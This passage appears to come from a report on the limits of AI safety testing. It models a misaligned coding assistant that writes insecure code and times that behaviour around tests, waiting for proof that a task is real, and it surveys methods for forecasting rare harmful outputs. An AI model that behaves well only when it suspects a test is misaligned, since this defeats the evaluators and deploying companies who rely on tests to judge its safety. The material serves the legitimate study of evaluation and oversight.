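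The main example is a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 uses only if it never catches the assistant writing insecure code. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code 1% of the time regardless of circumstances, its probability of passing every test would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so passing would be strong evidence of safety.

An assistant that always recognises tests can pass them all and write insecure code afterwards, so passing provides no evidence. If it can't tell tests from real use, it has to choose one probability p of writing insecure code in both. Suppose it gains 1 for each insecure program it writes after release and nothing otherwise. Its expected gain is

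(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p

This is highest when p is 1/1,001. The assistant then has about a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes, it writes about ten insecure programs in 10,000 uses. Realistic tests therefore catch it more often than not and give it a reason to write fewer insecure programs after release.

The result changes if a few real tasks, but no tests, contain proof that they are real. If 1% of real tasks do, an assistant that writes insecure code only when it sees such proof passes every test and then writes about 100 insecure programs. In this model, waiting for proof is the best strategy whenever more than about one real task in 1,000 contains it. Adding tests doesn't help, because it gives the assistant more reason to wait.

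These calculations are goal-based, since they start from the assistant's payoffs. They also show that a behaviour-based forecast needs a record that includes the clues the agent could use in deployment. Deployment simulation comes closer to providing such a record than conventional tests do. But even if average rates of suspicion are similar in simulated and real conversations, a few real conversations could still contain proof that they are real.

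Some people would wait for stronger evidence that AI systems plan around tests before worrying about it. Kovařík and colleagues reply that such a system might escape detection, and that solutions take time to develop. Others expect developers to be able to keep making tests realistic, or to detect deception by examining a model's internals. Kovařík and colleagues regard this as speculation about future methods, and note that a system might learn to evade internal checks too. The results from deployment simulation give the optimists' view some support in the case of today's chatbots.

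The opposite objection is that tests will eventually fail against far more capable systems, so improving the tests creates false confidence. Kovařík and colleagues think the evidence is inconclusive. They also warn against relying on their own simple models, which leave out harms that testers can't recognise.

### Actions too rare to appear in the sample

Even an agent that never reacts to tests can do something too rare for them to catch. If an action occurs once in 10 million conversations, the probability that a sample of 1 million contains no example is

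(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.90

A billion conversations would contain about 100 examples. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

A language model may refuse a dangerous request every time a tester tries it and still have a small probability of complying. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this probability for each query in a sample, then use the highest values to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

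Q(n) is the probability level that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n, log(−ln Q(n)) falls linearly with log n. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives conditions under which this holds approximately. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest probabilities in the sample.

For example, suppose Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the method assumes that each further tenfold increase in n also reduces it by a third.

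| Number of queries, n | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

A tester who tries 1,000 queries would probably see no failures, but could forecast that the most failure-prone of 100,000 queries would fail about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, using queries that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query, among up to 90,000, would elicit such instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000.

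The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries' scores had an average error of 2.4 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

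Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, because that takes little computation. A model can express the same instructions in many ways, so the true probability of harm may be much higher. A smaller experiment sampled complete replies, and there the method was right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to estimate the probability that a model gives any harmful reply. The method alters the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then samples replies from the altered model. To correct for the alteration, it weights each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

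Suppose the altered model gives harmful replies 10% of the time, and each is 1,000 times less probable under the original. Then 500 samples from the altered model contain about 50 harmful replies, and the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original 500 times would usually produce no harmful replies. In the reported experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights and a reliable way to recognise harmful replies.

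They also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about others. Estimates from 30% of a set of reworded requests did predict the worst cases in the remaining 70%. But the random split put versions of the same 309 requests in both parts, which made prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

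Both methods assume that the sampled queries resemble the ones the model will receive. Jones and colleagues didn't test users who change their requests in response to the model, and they checked forecasts only for query sets up to about a thousand times the size of the sample. If an agent misbehaves only after a particular clue, its probability of misbehaving could be close to zero on every query without that clue. The ten highest probabilities in a sample of those queries would contain no information about what the agent does when the clue appears.
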